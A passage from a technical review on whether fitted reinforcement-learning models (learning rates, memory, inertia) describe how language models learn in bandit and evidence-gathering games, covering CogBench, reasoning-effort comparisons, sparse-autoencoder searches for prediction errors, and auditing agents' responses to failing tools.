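| Feature and outcome | Coefficient | z-value |
|---|---|---|
| More parameters, higher performance | 0.277 ± 0.039 | 14.1 |
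| More parameters, more model-based | 0.481 ± 0.22 | 4.2 |
| RLHF, better metacognition | 0.461 ± 0.15 | 5.9 |
| Open-source, less risk taking | −0.612 ± 0.11 | −11.4 |

The first error term, given as 0.39 in the preprint, is almost certainly a misprint for 0.039. An error of 0.39 would make the effect of size on performance indistinguishable from zero, which is inconsistent with its z-value of 14.1. The other three error terms are 95% margins that match their z-values, and calculating the first margin the same way gives 0.039. The published version of *CogBench* covers 40 models, and its coefficients may differ slightly from the preprint's.

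Neither the amount of training data nor training on code had a substantial effect on performance or model-basedness. The paper reports no regression for the learning rate or the optimism bias, so it does not show whether either changes with model size.

The evidence on size is also thinner than 35 models suggests. Fine-tuning doesn't change the number of parameters, and the study groups the models under only 12 base models. All six proprietary models are listed with at least 100 billion parameters, and no open model has more than 70 billion, so a regression can hardly separate the effect of size from everything else that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did differently, including any hidden instructions they added to the prompt. The companies had not disclosed many of the details in the list, so it relies on the researchers' best available knowledge.

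The finding on RLHF has a similar weakness. On a two-dimensional map of the ten metrics, models with RLHF were about twice as close to people as models without it. Such maps distort distances, so the researchers also measured distance on the original metrics, where the RLHF models were 11.7% closer on average.

The two groups of models also differ in other ways. The feedback group contains 11 of the 35 models, counting the two Claude models, which learned from AI feedback. Five of those 11 are proprietary, compared with one of the other 24. The list counts the two Vicuna models as RLHF models, although their developers trained them with supervised learning on chat transcripts. Changes in risk taking or discounting alone can shrink a distance computed over ten metrics, without any change in how the models learn from reward.

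In the study, Llama-2-70 and its chat version, which had RLHF, performed about equally well but differed markedly in risk taking, temporal discounting and random exploration. These differences may be due to RLHF. The paper does not list learning rate or optimism bias among them.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

A prompt can change how much a language model reasons without changing its weights, so the same model can be compared with and without the added reasoning. *CogBench* added one of two requests to the prompts of GPT-4, Claude-1, Claude-2, Google's text-bison and Llama 2. The chain-of-thought request was to break the problem into steps. The step-back request was to name the relevant concepts and principles first, then reason from them.

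| Request | Accuracy of probability judgements | Model-basedness |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +9% | +65% |
| Step back | +3% | +119% |

The last column gives the change in the regression coefficient for the interaction between reward and transition, which the step-back request slightly more than doubled. This does not mean that the models planned in twice as many rounds, because more consistent choices also raise the coefficient. The ships' names gave away their usual destinations, so a model that first writes down the principles of the game could state that naming rule and then apply it every time.

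The requests changed the format of the reply as well. Models answered with a single token in the standard version but could write up to 300 tokens with these requests, and some began to produce chaotic text. These averages also give more weight to models with more precise estimates, so one or two models may account for much of the increase.

### Reasoning effort in an evidence-gathering game

Guiomar and colleagues ran a stronger paired test on models from 2025. Their game separates two skills that a bandit task mixes: choosing what information to seek and drawing the right conclusion from it.

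There are four buttons, and each press shows red or green. One button shows red 90% of the time and the other three 50% of the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the button that favours red. Only this final answer earns points. In each round some buttons are hidden at random, so the player must choose another when its favourite is missing.

The researchers recruited 50 people, 46 of whom completed all 100 games, and tested 28 language models, eight of them at both low and high reasoning effort. An ideal player succeeds in 67.8% of games, and people succeeded in about 61%.

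To see where a player falls short, the researchers keep its button presses but replace its final answer with the most probable button given those presses. Inference loss is this corrected score minus the player's real score, and sampling loss is the ideal player's score minus the corrected score. People lost 5.8 percentage points to inference and 1.5 to sampling.

Across the eight paired models, high effort cut the inference loss by 10.9 points on average and the sampling loss by 3.0, a significant difference (paired test, p = 0.015). The inference loss was larger at low effort, at about 14 points compared with 8 for sampling, but it also fell by a larger proportion, roughly 80% compared with 40%. It fell in every model except Grok 3 mini, where it was already below 2 points at low effort.

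With these odds, the best sampling policy in this game is to press whichever visible button is currently most likely to be the red one, so there is no benefit to exploring neglected buttons. The remaining sampling loss therefore doesn't measure directed exploration, which thinking increased in the short bandit games of Zhang and colleagues.

### The fitted parameters behind those losses

The behavioural model starts from Bayes' rule and lets the player depart from it in specific ways. On a logarithmic scale, a red result adds 0.59 to the evidence for the button pressed and a green result subtracts 1.61. The player's memory $h(a)$ adds up these amounts for button $a$ after weighting each by its age. With $T$ rounds in total, the result of round $u$ has weight

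$$w_u=\begin{cases}e^{-\mu(T-u)} & \mu>0 \text{ (forgetful)}\\ 1 & \mu=0 \text{ (perfect)}\\ e^{\mu(u-1)} & \mu<0 \text{ (stubborn)}\end{cases}$$

Guiomar and colleagues write $\beta$ for the memory parameter, here $\mu$ to keep it apart from the inverse temperature. A forgetful player relies on recent results and a stubborn one on the earliest. The final answer follows

$$p(a)\propto \omega(a)\,e^{\kappa h(a)}$$

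where $\omega(a)$ is a fixed preference for a button's letter and the choice sharpness $\kappa$ acts as an inverse temperature. Button presses use the same memory, with a sharpness that grows during the game. An inertia parameter $\gamma$ multiplies the odds of pressing the last button again by $e^{\gamma}$.

In one game from the study, button A had shown three reds and one green, C five reds and two greens, and B and D one of each. One green cancels out almost three reds, so A is the best answer, with a 44% probability of being correct, compared with 29% for C. A player with perfect memory and no letter preference names A 44% of the time at $\kappa=1$ and 62% of the time at $\kappa=2$. At low reasoning effort, the open model gpt-oss-20b wrote that C had been red twice and answered C. At high effort, it listed every round, compared the share of reds for each button, and answered A.

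The table shows the fitted values at low and then high effort.

| Player | Memory $\mu$ | Choice sharpness $\kappa$ | Inertia $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | −0.04 → −0.01 | 0.67 → 2.06 | 1.45 → 0.05 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.10 → −0.02 | 1.23 → 1.99 | 0.42 → 0.26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.07 → −0.04 | 0.54 → 1.61 | 0.60 → 0.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.26 → −0.06 | 0.70 → 1.74 | 1.05 → 0.09 |
| Grok 3 mini | −0.01 → 0.01 | 1.71 → 1.94 | 0.05 → 0.05 |
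| GLM-4.5 | 0.22 → −0.02 | 0.66 → 1.88 | 0.86 → 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −0.09 → −0.01 | 1.18 → 1.61 | 0.51 → 0.05 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −2.34 → −0.05 | 0.25 → 1.60 | 0.55 → 0.32 |
| People | 0.08 | 1.71 | 0.06 |

Choice sharpness rose with reasoning in all eight models. If reasoning had no effect, all eight would change in the same direction by chance once in 128 times. Memory moved closer to perfect in every model except Grok 3 mini, where it was already almost perfect. Inertia fell in seven of the eight. GPT-5's odds of pressing the same button again were 4.3 times what the evidence warranted at low reasoning effort and 1.05 times at high effort.

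The inertia values of 0.05 are the lowest that the fit allowed, so some of these models may have had no inertia, or a slight tendency to switch.

Choice sharpness moved towards the human value, but memory went past the human level towards perfect memory, so Guiomar and colleagues are only partly right to describe the changes as a move towards the human region of the parameter space. At the human value of 0.08 for the memory parameter, a result from ten rounds earlier has 44% of the weight of the latest one. Every model at high effort weighted old and new results more evenly. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost exactly matched the human value before it reasoned and was further from it afterwards.

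Letter preferences shrank less. With no preference, each button would have a weight of 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro's weight for pressing A fell from 0.61 at low reasoning effort to 0.51 at high effort, compared with 0.28 for people.

### How far to trust these fits

The researchers simulated new games from each player's fitted parameters and fitted those games with the same procedure, 15 times per player. This generally recovered the original parameters, except for the memory parameter of near-random players. Games simulated from the fits also reproduced the players' losses, with a correlation of 0.95 for inference and 0.75 for sampling.

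For every player, the fitted model also predicted new choices better than a baseline that uses only how often that player picks each button. But the improvement was nearly as large for Centaur 8B, which performs near chance, as for people, so this check is less demanding than it looks. The likely reason is that the fitted model accounts for which buttons are hidden. If the baseline does not, ruling out hidden buttons would by itself improve the log-likelihood by about 6.5 units per game for a player who chooses at random among the visible buttons, and the average improvement was 6.3.

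The estimates for gpt-oss-20b at low effort are hard to believe. A memory value of −2.34 means the second result has a tenth of the weight of the first, and later ones have almost none. Together with a sharpness of 0.25, this would produce the right answer in about 26% of games, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, but the model succeeded in 46%. One possible cause is that the equations use a single memory parameter for button presses and final answers, and presses outnumber answers by 8.5 to 1 on average. If the model largely ignored later results when pressing buttons but reread the record before answering, the fit would mostly reflect the presses. The published values are also averages over several fits, so they can form a combination that no single fit had. The large change in this model's memory parameter is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, though the other seven pairs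 don't depend on it.

These eight pairs compare more reasoning with less in networks that had all been trained to reason, so they do not show the effect of that training on the weights. The study's only evidence on that effect is a regression across 19 open models, grouped into reasoning models, models that wrote out a chain of thought, and "base" models that had to answer in one token. This grouping explained 59% of the variation in choice sharpness, while model size explained 15%. However, the groups differ in both their training and how much text the models could write, and many of the "base" models had been instruction-tuned.

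### Base models and their tuned versions

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of true base models with their tuned versions, using pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. They collected 25.9 million responses from about 208,000 people in hundreds of experiments and measured how much probability each model gave to those responses, rather than comparing fitted parameters.

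In almost every pair, the base model predicted people's responses better than its instruction-tuned or reasoning-trained counterpart. The average effect was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for instruction tuning and 0.14 for reasoning training, but it is growing in newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, it rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5. Greater decisiveness alone would not change a model's most probable response, but the tuned models' top responses matched people's less often, so decisiveness cannot fully explain the effect.

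This seems to contradict the finding in *CogBench* that RLHF makes models more like people. However, *CogBench* measured models' own play, while the newer study measured their predictions of people's choices, and the two studies tested different generations of models. Where the results do conflict, the newer one deserves more weight because that study compared each model with its own base model.

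The evidence on each effect is as follows:

| Effect | Comparison | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning sharpens final answers, improves memory and tends to reduce inertia | Eight models at low and high effort | Paired |
| Reasoning prompts raise model-basedness | Five models with and without the request | Paired, but the score also reflects consistency |
| Tuning makes people's choices harder to predict | Base models and their tuned versions | Paired, but not a fitted parameter |
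| Larger models are more model-based | 35 models, 12 base models | Correlation |
| RLHF models behave more like people | 11 models against 24 others | Correlation |
| Reasoning models answer more sharply | 19 open models | Correlation |

No published study appears to have fitted the same learning model to a base network and its tuned version and compared their learning rates, or how differently they learn from wins and losses. The relative value bias in gemma-7b shows that a base model can have this bias, but not whether tuning strengthens it. Fitted parameters could also be compared before and after training a model directly on bandit tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) studies this kind of training and examines greediness, the gap between a model's knowledge and its actions, and a bias towards frequent actions. A choice kernel fitted before and after the training would directly measure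 the bias towards frequent actions.

The Olmo models are well suited to the missing experiment because the whole family is open. An experimenter could give the base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions identical prepared records of past plays, in plain and chat formats, and measure the probability each version assigns to each option. Changing one old win to a loss, as in the recovery test described earlier, would show how quickly that outcome's influence fades in each version. The learning rate depends only on this fading, so the comparison would hold even if tuning had made the network's choices more deterministic overall. For the reasoning version, the experimenter would need to average over many sampled chains of reasoning.

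## Whether a fitted model reveals the algorithm being run

If a base model and its tuned version had different fitted learning rates, we would know that the two networks respond differently to past rewards. But neither network necessarily computes values and prediction errors, because other procedures could lead to the same choices.

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining an information-processing system. The top level is the problem the system solves, which in a bandit task is earning as much as possible from options with unknown payoffs. The middle level is the algorithm, meaning the quantities the system keeps and the steps it uses to update and apply them. The bottom level is the implementation, meaning the neurons or network weights that carry out those steps. The Rescorla-Wagner equations have the form of an algorithm, so a researcher who finds that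 they fit a language model's choices well may claim to have found the algorithm the model runs.

### From good predictions to an algorithm

The argument for such a claim usually runs like this:

1. The fitted learning model predicts the player's choices well.
2. Rival models predict them worse.
3. Therefore the player computes prediction errors and values.

The claim that a fitted model predicts choices well needs a standard of comparison, because a rule that always repeats the last choice predicts a repetitive player very well. Whether the model predicts better than its rivals depends on which rivals the analyst included. Concluding that the language model runs the fitted algorithm also requires that no algorithm outside the comparison would have produced the same choices.

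That further premise can be false, as a simple example shows. Suppose exactly one of two machines wins each round, every win pays the same, and the record lists both outcomes. One player starts both machines at a value of 0.5, updates both values every round with a learning rate of 0.6, and picks the higher-valued machine. Another player keeps no values, but looks up which machine won the last round and picks that one.

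From the second round on, these two players always make the same choice. Each round multiplies the old gap between the values by 0.4 and adds 0.6 in favour of the latest winner. The old gap is never larger than 1, so the latest winner always has the higher value.

Fitted to the lookup player's choices, the Rescorla-Wagner model would predict every choice after the first, and a habit model and a slow learner would do worse. Both premises would be true even though the lookup player has no values or prediction errors.

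Wins of different sizes distinguish the two players within two rounds. If both values start at zero and A gives 100 points, then B gives 10, the value learner values A at 24 and B at 6. It therefore picks A next, while the lookup player picks B. In published tasks, too, one algorithm's choices can resemble another's, though more subtly. Some model-free players show the signature of planning, and an ideal learner's choices look optimistically biased.

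Some pairs of different algorithms produce the same output for every history. For example, take a learning rate of 0.3, a starting value of 0.5, and a player who wins, loses and wins again on one machine. The player can compute a prediction error after each outcome and use it to update its estimate from 0.5 to 0.65, 0.455 and then 0.6185. Another player can reach 0.6185 without computing any prediction errors, by waiting until the moment of choice, rereading the three outcomes (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), and adding them up with weights of 0.147, 0.21 and 0.3, plus 0.343 times the starting value.

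A language model has the whole record in its prompt, so it could use either method, and no experiment on choices alone could show which one it uses.

### Accurate predictors that respond wrongly

Xie tested whether a model that predicts choices also identifies the process behind them, using synthetic players whose algorithm was known because Xie had written it. In the first task, each player made 200 choices among four options with drifting payoffs. The players learned values with the Rescorla-Wagner update and also tended to either repeat or avoid their last choice. A weight between 0 and 1 set how much learned value mattered relative to that tendency. Players took their preferred option 90% of the time and otherwise chose at random.

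For each of seven weights, Xie trained four predictors on 1,000 players and tested them on 250 others. Two were neural networks trained from scratch, a small transformer and a GRU (a network that carries a memory from one step to the next). The other two were Llama 3.1 70B, fine-tuned on the players' records, and a plain Rescorla-Wagner model with one learning rate and one inverse temperature for all players.

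The test kept each player's recorded choices but replaced the rewards with another player's. Each predictor then predicted the next choice from the altered record. Xie could also calculate how the true process would respond to the same record, which is impossible with human data.

The table gives results for a weight of 1, where only reward matters. The first two columns are the geometric mean probabilities of the player's actual choices, converted from Xie's figures. The third is the average rise in prediction loss, in nats (natural-log units).

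| | Real rewards | Swapped rewards | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True process | 70% | 9% | 2.067 |
| GRU | 66% | 42% | 0.458 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 68% | 56% | 0.194 |
| Small transformer | 63% | 58% | 0.084 |

With real rewards, Llama predicted the players' choices almost as well as the true process did. Its predictions changed little after the swap, which would wrongly suggest that the players hardly used rewards, when in fact they used nothing else. Players who follow rewards also repeat their choices, so a network can predict well from past choices while making little use of the rewards.

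The plain Rescorla-Wagner model predicted worse than all three networks, with a typical probability of 57%, but its response to the swap was closer to the true one. Xie measured how far each predictor's changes in choice probability were from the true changes, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The Rescorla-Wagner model scored 0.41, the GRU 0.50, Llama 0.54 and the transformer 0.59. By my calculation from the other figures, a predictor that ignored the swap would score about 0.57, so the transformer did no better than if it had not responded at all.

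This result does not favour simple models in general. In a second task, players searched 5 × 5 grids where neighbouring squares gave similar rewards. The plain Rescorla-Wagner model cannot apply what it learns about one square to its neighbours, and Llama outperformed it in both prediction (a loss of 1.95 nats against 2.18) and response to the swap (0.37 against 0.49). The loss of a model fitted with the correct equations rose by 1.44 nats, close to the true process's 1.50.

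Correct equations also helped in the first task, even where the parameters were uncertain. At every weight, several parameter settings fitted exactly equally well for at least 85% of players.

How much the loss rises also depends on how the rewards are edited. In a separate set of players, swapping rewards raised the true process's loss by 2.06 nats, while replacing every reward with the constant 50 raised it by 1.04. Deleting the rewards raised the transformer's loss by 0.26 nats even at a weight of 0, where the players' choices did not depend on reward. This is probably because deletion shifts the remaining entries into positions unlike those in the transformer's training data.

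Xie's networks, like Centaur, predicted players' choices rather than playing for reward themselves, so the results don't show how Llama itself would learn in a bandit task. When an analyst fits a Rescorla-Wagner model to a language model's choices, the language model is the player and the Rescorla-Wagner model is the predictor. Here too, a predictor that fits the recorded choices well may still respond wrongly when the record is changed.

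An experimenter can check this with a language model by putting the swapped record in the prompt and comparing the next choice with the fitted equations' prediction. Even if they agree, the test covers only inputs and outputs, and Xie notes that matching a response is a narrower achievement than recovering the player's hidden states.

### Looking for prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched a network for the quantities in the equations. They used Llama 3 70B and looked for temporal-difference errors, which extend the prediction error to tasks where an action may pay off only later:

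$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $r$ is the immediate reward, and $s'$ is the next situation. The discount $\gamma$ sets how much future reward counts. When $\gamma=0$, $\delta$ is the Rescorla-Wagner prediction error. Q-learning adds a fraction of $\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$ after each step.

Llama processes each token in 80 successive blocks and represents it between blocks as a list of 8,192 numbers. A single number often helps represent several unrelated concepts, so searching the list directly gives results that are hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the list from a set of features, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero for any one token. Ideally, each remaining feature stands for one concept. Demircan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder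 for every block and task, then correlated its features with the errors a Q-learning model would make on the same sequence.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right to reach an apple or an orange, then chose left or right again for points. It played 100 runs of 30 episodes, with random actions in the first seven episodes. In the second, it read the moves of agents that had learned to cross a 5 × 5 grid through Q-learning, and predicted their next moves. In the third, it read a random walk through 15 words linked in three clusters and predicted the next word. This task had no rewards, so the errors came from a model that learns which words tend to follow each word, either immediately or later.

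| Task | Correlation of the features with the error | After the researchers switched the features off |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and orange | 0.58 (one feature, block 34) | Fewer points, and choices less like Q-learning |
| Grid | At least 0.75 (four features, block 40 onwards) | Worse predictions of the agent's moves |
| Word sequence | 0.60 at its highest (one feature off, block 64) | Accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9% |

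In the first two tasks, switching off the features least correlated with the error had little or no such effect. Forcing the apple-and-orange feature to −10 also weakened the traces of values and errors in later representations. When the payoffs or routes changed partway through a run, the feature jumped much as the error did.

Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama implements temporal-difference learning in context. Their interventions are much stronger evidence for this than a correlation would be, because they show that the features affect behaviour. They do not yet show that the features play the same role as the temporal-difference error in Q-learning.

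The interventions were not specific enough to show that Llama uses an error signal. Q-learning does well in the apple-and-orange task, so anything that damages Llama's play will make its choices less like those of Q-learning. An error signal should have a more specific effect, raising the value of one action after a better-than-expected result and lowering it after a worse one. The comparison features don't settle the question either, because a feature with almost no correlation to the error may hardly ever be active, and switching it off would then change little in any case.

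Q-learning computes a prediction error when an outcome arrives, then updates its value estimate. The recordings of gemma-7b's units in the apple-and-orange task can't show that sequence, because they come from the word "pick", just before each choice.

The behavioural comparison behind the search was also weak. Q-learning had a log loss of 2,729, against 2,864 for a version that counted only immediate reward and 5,745 for a repetition model. The repetition model did worse than chance, which would be impossible if its repetition weight had been freely fitted, because a weight of zero gives even odds. If these scores are totals over all choices, Q-learning typically gave the chosen option a probability of 55% to 63%, depending on whether the random episodes are included, and the immediate-reward version was only about 1.5 percentage points lower.

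The apple-and-orange game also had fixed routes and payoffs in its basic form, so it lacked the rare transitions that help separate planning from model-free learning. A player could do well by looking up the best-paying route in the record. The researchers also had to choose how many past steps the Q-learning model averages the error over. They chose four because it matched both the behaviour and the internal activity well, which makes the match somewhat less surprising.

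In the grid task, Llama was predicting the behavior of a separate agent that was doing the learning. A network can represent another agent's errors without learning the way that agent does.

The word-sequence task is closer to what Llama ordinarily does. The best features correlated with the temporal-difference errors at 0.60, but at only 0.18 with a measure of surprise based on counted transitions. Each word had four equally likely successors, so the highest expected accuracy was 25%, while guessing among all 15 words would give about 7%. Switching off the feature removed only about 30% of Llama's advantage over guessing. The correlation with the error also recovered quickly in later blocks, so the signal either had other sources or was not the only route to the answer.

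Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one family of models, that their autoencoders work only for the task they were trained on, and that they have not traced the circuit that produces the signal. They also suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model.

### A memory state in gpt-oss-20b

A fitted model can also predict how a language model's internal activity should change during a game. Guiomar and colleagues tried this with gpt-oss-20b in their four-button game, using the memory state from their fitted model. The fitted memory was nearly perfect at high reasoning effort and dominated by the earliest results at low effort.

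The researchers chose a game in which the evidence favoured button C until about round 11 and then favoured A. They expected the network's activity to move from a region associated with choosing C to one associated with choosing A, but only at high effort.

They recorded activity in 50 games at each effort level, averaging over the last five tokens of the reasoning in each round. A linear readout could predict the chosen button from this activity, with an $R^2$ above 0.8. For each button, they then averaged the activity from rounds in which the model had chosen it, and tracked which of these averages was closest to the current activity. In the example game at high effort, the activity was closest to C's average until round 12, then briefly to B's, and to A's from round 14 on. At low effort, it was closest to C's throughout.

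The pattern matches the prediction, but this part of the study covers a single game, and Guiomar and colleagues describe the evidence as correlational. The match also adds less to the behavioural evidence than it seems to, because they defined the regions by the model's own choices. Activity that reflects only the current choice would follow the same path, and the fitted memory state, which predicts those choices, would match that activity too. The low-effort prediction also rests on a memory estimate that fits the model's final answers poorly.

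The readout used activity from the second of 24 layers, close to the input, and the end of a reasoning trace often names the answer. Part of the signal could therefore come from the written letter. A readout trained at one effort level failed at the other, which counts somewhat against this, because the same letter should look similar at both levels. But a constant shift in activity between the two levels could also make a readout fail.

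Rounds in which the model's favourite button is hidden offer a better test. If the activity in those rounds stayed near the hidden favourite, it would reflect a belief and not just the next press.

### Values that a network holds but does not use

A network can contain information that has little influence on what it does. Luo, Pan and colleagues (*Represented but Not Used*, 2026) found this in two Qwen2.5 models and GPT-OSS-20B. In one task, the models crossed a 5 × 5 grid but could see only the cells next to them. The researchers defined the value of a move by the remaining distance to the goal, given the part of the map seen so far. They then trained a linear readout to predict this value from each model's activity.

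In 34% to 58% of the situations, the readout ranked the best move first while the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in at most 1.8%. The readout was trained on the correct answers, so its success shows that the network's activity contains enough information to rank the moves. This is weaker evidence that the network ranked them itself. However, the readout also worked where a detour made straight-line distance misleading.

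Luo and colleagues then tried to change the models' decisions. Pushing the activity in the direction the readout used had small and inconsistent effects. They also measured how activity naturally changes when the values of actions change, for example when a cell on an otherwise identical map becomes blocked. Adding that change to the activity shifted the models' preferences more reliably, especially in later layers. In a simulated shopping task, it raised the larger Qwen model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452.

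These were planning tasks, with values that came from a map or simulated continuations rather than a history of payoffs, but the result is relevant to any search for learned values. The network may not use the direction from which a researcher can best decode a value. Decoding a value therefore doesn't show that it guides choice, and failing to steer choices along that direction doesn't show that the network lacks the value.

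*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for prediction errors while a model solves a problem. It estimates the chance of success after each paragraph of the model's answer by sampling many continuations, and defines the error as the change in that chance from one paragraph to the next. It then trains a readout to find neurons that carry this error. Such a signal would reflect the model's chance of solving the current problem, but would not show that the model revises an option's value after a payoff.

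### Guides or redescriptions

Researchers disagree about what a fitted model contributes to this search. Guiomar and colleagues treat it as a guide that narrows the many computations a long reasoning trace could involve to a few quantities, each with a predicted value in every round. Demircan and colleagues could search Llama's 80 blocks only because the equations gave them values to correlate with. They also cite a precedent from neuroscience, where experiments in several species have linked dopamine to errors like those in temporal-difference learning.

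On the other view, a fitted model only summarises behaviour. The same learning rate and inverse temperature would describe a network that updates values, one that rereads the record of past choices and rewards, and, in some tasks, one that repeats the last rewarded choice. Matching parameters then give no reason to expect similar behaviour in a task where these algorithms would produce different choices.

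*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* gives the most developed recent case for caution. It disputes the claim that Centaur works in a human-like way. When a machine's output matches a human's, it calls it the ascription fallacy to explain the machine with the theory that explains the human. Using a bird's muscles to explain how an aeroplane flies would be the same mistake.

The paper gives three reasons why it is easy to make this mistake with Centaur. Centaur was trained to match human choices, so its agreement with them is expected. Many different mechanisms can produce the same choices. And a correlation between its internal activity and human brain scans could arise because both reflect the structure of the task.

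To test the third point, the researchers gave three general language models an example pattern of activity levels for 14 brain regions and asked them to write down such a pattern at each decision in the two-step task. The average correlation with real human patterns was between 0.86 and 0.93, although the magnitudes were far off. As the paper acknowledges, much of the match probably came from copying the example's general profile. Correlating a network's features with a learning model carries a similar risk, because two signals can agree due to something stable in the task rather than because they change together after each outcome.

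The paper's positive claim about Centaur is less secure. It credits Centaur with meeting only one of four structural requirements for human-like play, keeping information between the first choice and the outcome. Centaur scores 0.17 out of 1 for structure, against 0.96 for matching human behaviour. According to the paper, Centaur lacks incremental learning because its weights stay fixed during the task. However, the paper's equation for incremental learning requires only that value estimates change after feedback, and a network could hold those estimates in its activity without changing its weights. Demircan and colleagues report this in a closely related Llama model.

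The paper also argues that Centaur does not use the transition odds to evaluate first choices, because Centaur has no explicit representation of those odds. But it did not search Centaur's internal activity for one. A network's general design can't prove that it lacks a mechanism, any more than its behaviour can prove that it has one.

*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* suggests that evidence from inside a language model can improve a cognitive model's equations. The researchers had language-model agents propose better models of people's two-step choices. Some proposals drew only on behaviour, while others also drew on the internal features of a language model simulating the same people. The table gives the fit to new data by AIC, which penalises extra parameters, as BIC does. Lower scores are better.

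| Model of people's choices | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original hybrid model | 268.8 | 478.3 |
| Improved from behaviour alone | 268.7 | 473.5 |
| Improved with internal features | 262.5 | 466.0 |

The search methods and budgets were the same, so the internal features seem to have helped the search find something useful that it had not found from choices alone. But the new equations were again judged by how well they predicted choices, so they are no better supported as an account of how people decide than any other well-fitting model.

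I think the two views are compatible if we separate a fit from what researchers do with it. A fit only redescribes behaviour until researchers find its quantities inside the network and show that they function as the equations specify. It can still be a good guide, because researchers would not otherwise know which quantities to look for. But searching for a fixed target across thousands of features in dozens of blocks will usually turn up a feature that correlates with it, whether or not the network uses that quantity.

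### What would justify an algorithmic claim

To show that a network learns by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, with a learning rate of 0.3 and an inverse temperature of 5, a researcher would need several kinds of evidence, each ruling out a different alternative.

| Evidence | Alternative it excludes |
|---|---|
| Correct predictions on histories where rival algorithms disagree | A simpler rule, such as picking the last winner |
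| The right change in choice when a reward in the record changes | Prediction from past choices alone |
| Internal activity that follows the prediction error, beyond its link with reward and choice | A signal for winning, or for the coming choice |
| The predicted change in later choices when that activity changes | Information the network holds but does not use, or general damage |
| The same results with new labels, stories and payoffs | A feature tied to one prompt |

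The third kind requires giving the same reward under different expectations. A reward of 1 produces a prediction error of 0.8 on an option valued at 0.2, but only 0.1 on an option valued at 0.9. Activity that tracks only the reward would be the same in both cases, whereas a prediction error signal should be eight times as large in the first.

For the fourth, the researcher would increase the signal where an outcome on option A appears in the record, by the amount that normally goes with an extra error of 0.2. The equations then predict that A's value should rise by 0.06 and the log odds of choosing A over B by 0.30, while B's value should not change. After two more choices of A, the effect on the log odds should have faded to 0.15. Switching a feature off and watching performance fall would not test any of these exact predictions.

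Even this might not distinguish updating from rereading, because a network could turn each outcome into an error-like signal and still add up the record only when it chooses. The researcher could therefore block the final token from reading any line of the record except the latest. A network that carries a running value forward would have stored it by then and should choose as before, while one that rereads the record should lose most of its information about earlier outcomes. In coin-toss experiments by Li, Wu and colleagues, the layout of past evidence changed how much weight the models gave it, which suggests that many models would lose this information.

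Outside researchers can observe the choices of closed models such as GPT-5.2 but can't record or change their internal activity. They can rule out many algorithms by testing a model on histories of choices and rewards after which the candidate algorithms would choose differently, but they can't tell apart two algorithms that always make the same choices.

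## Fitted parameters as a way to audit how agents learn

A company about to let an AI agent handle its bookings needs to know how the agent will respond when something goes wrong. It may not care which algorithm the network runs. A fitted learning rate would be useful to the company if it predicted the agent's response, even if nothing inside the network corresponded to it.

A learning disposition is a stable pattern in how an agent responds to feedback, such as dropping a method after two failures or persisting through ten. It is a kind of propensity, a term that *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) uses for systematic tendencies in behaviour, as distinct from capabilities.

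Performance scores can hide these dispositions. Two agents may complete equally many tasks while their tools work and differ only once a tool breaks.

An audit of this kind tests the model together with its prompt, memory and tools. The software that connects these parts is called a harness. If one harness keeps every error message and another deletes old ones, the same model may stop using a broken tool sooner with one than with the other, so a result for one combination may not hold for another.

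Evaluators have begun to measure AI systems' propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the EU's AI Code of Practice as one reason for measuring propensities and provides multiple-choice tests for 28 of them, from risk aversion to Machiavellianism. None of the 28 concerns learning from feedback. The experiments below are research studies, not audits used to decide whether an agent could be deployed.

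### A tool that starts to fail

Suppose an agent values a tool at 1 after many successes, counts each failure as 0, and switches to a backup when the value falls below 0.5. If its learning rate for losses is $\alpha^-$, the value after $n$ failures in a row is

$$V_n = (1-\alpha^-)^n$$

With a loss learning rate of 0.10, the value is 0.53 after six failures and 0.48 after seven, so the agent switches after seven failed calls. With a rate of 0.30, the value is 0.49 after two failures.

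An auditor could use these rates to predict how much time or money the agent would waste during an outage. The prediction is less precise if the agent chooses by the softmax rule. With a backup valued at 0.5 and an inverse temperature of 5, the slow learner has a 62% chance of trying the backup by its fourth failure, and the fast learner has a 64% chance by its second.

To test the prediction, the auditor would record it in advance, give the agent ordinary work in its own harness, and make the tool fail from a randomly chosen call onward. The auditor would also run controls in which the tool keeps working, to measure how often the agent switches away from it without a failure.

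The auditor should also vary how long the tool works before it breaks. If the tool's estimated value is 1 when it breaks, a loss learning rate of 0.10 predicts that the agent will leave after 7 failures, whether the tool has worked 5 times or 50. An agent that weighs all outcomes equally would leave after 6 failures if the tool had worked 5 times and after 51 if it had worked 50 times. Fitting a learning rate only to short games could miss this difference.

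### The set-shifting test

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, ran a similar experiment without fitting a learning model. Agents scheduled meetings in Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. To find free slots, they had three groups of five tools, which differed only in their names and descriptions. Only one group worked at a time, and the other two returned only a failure message.

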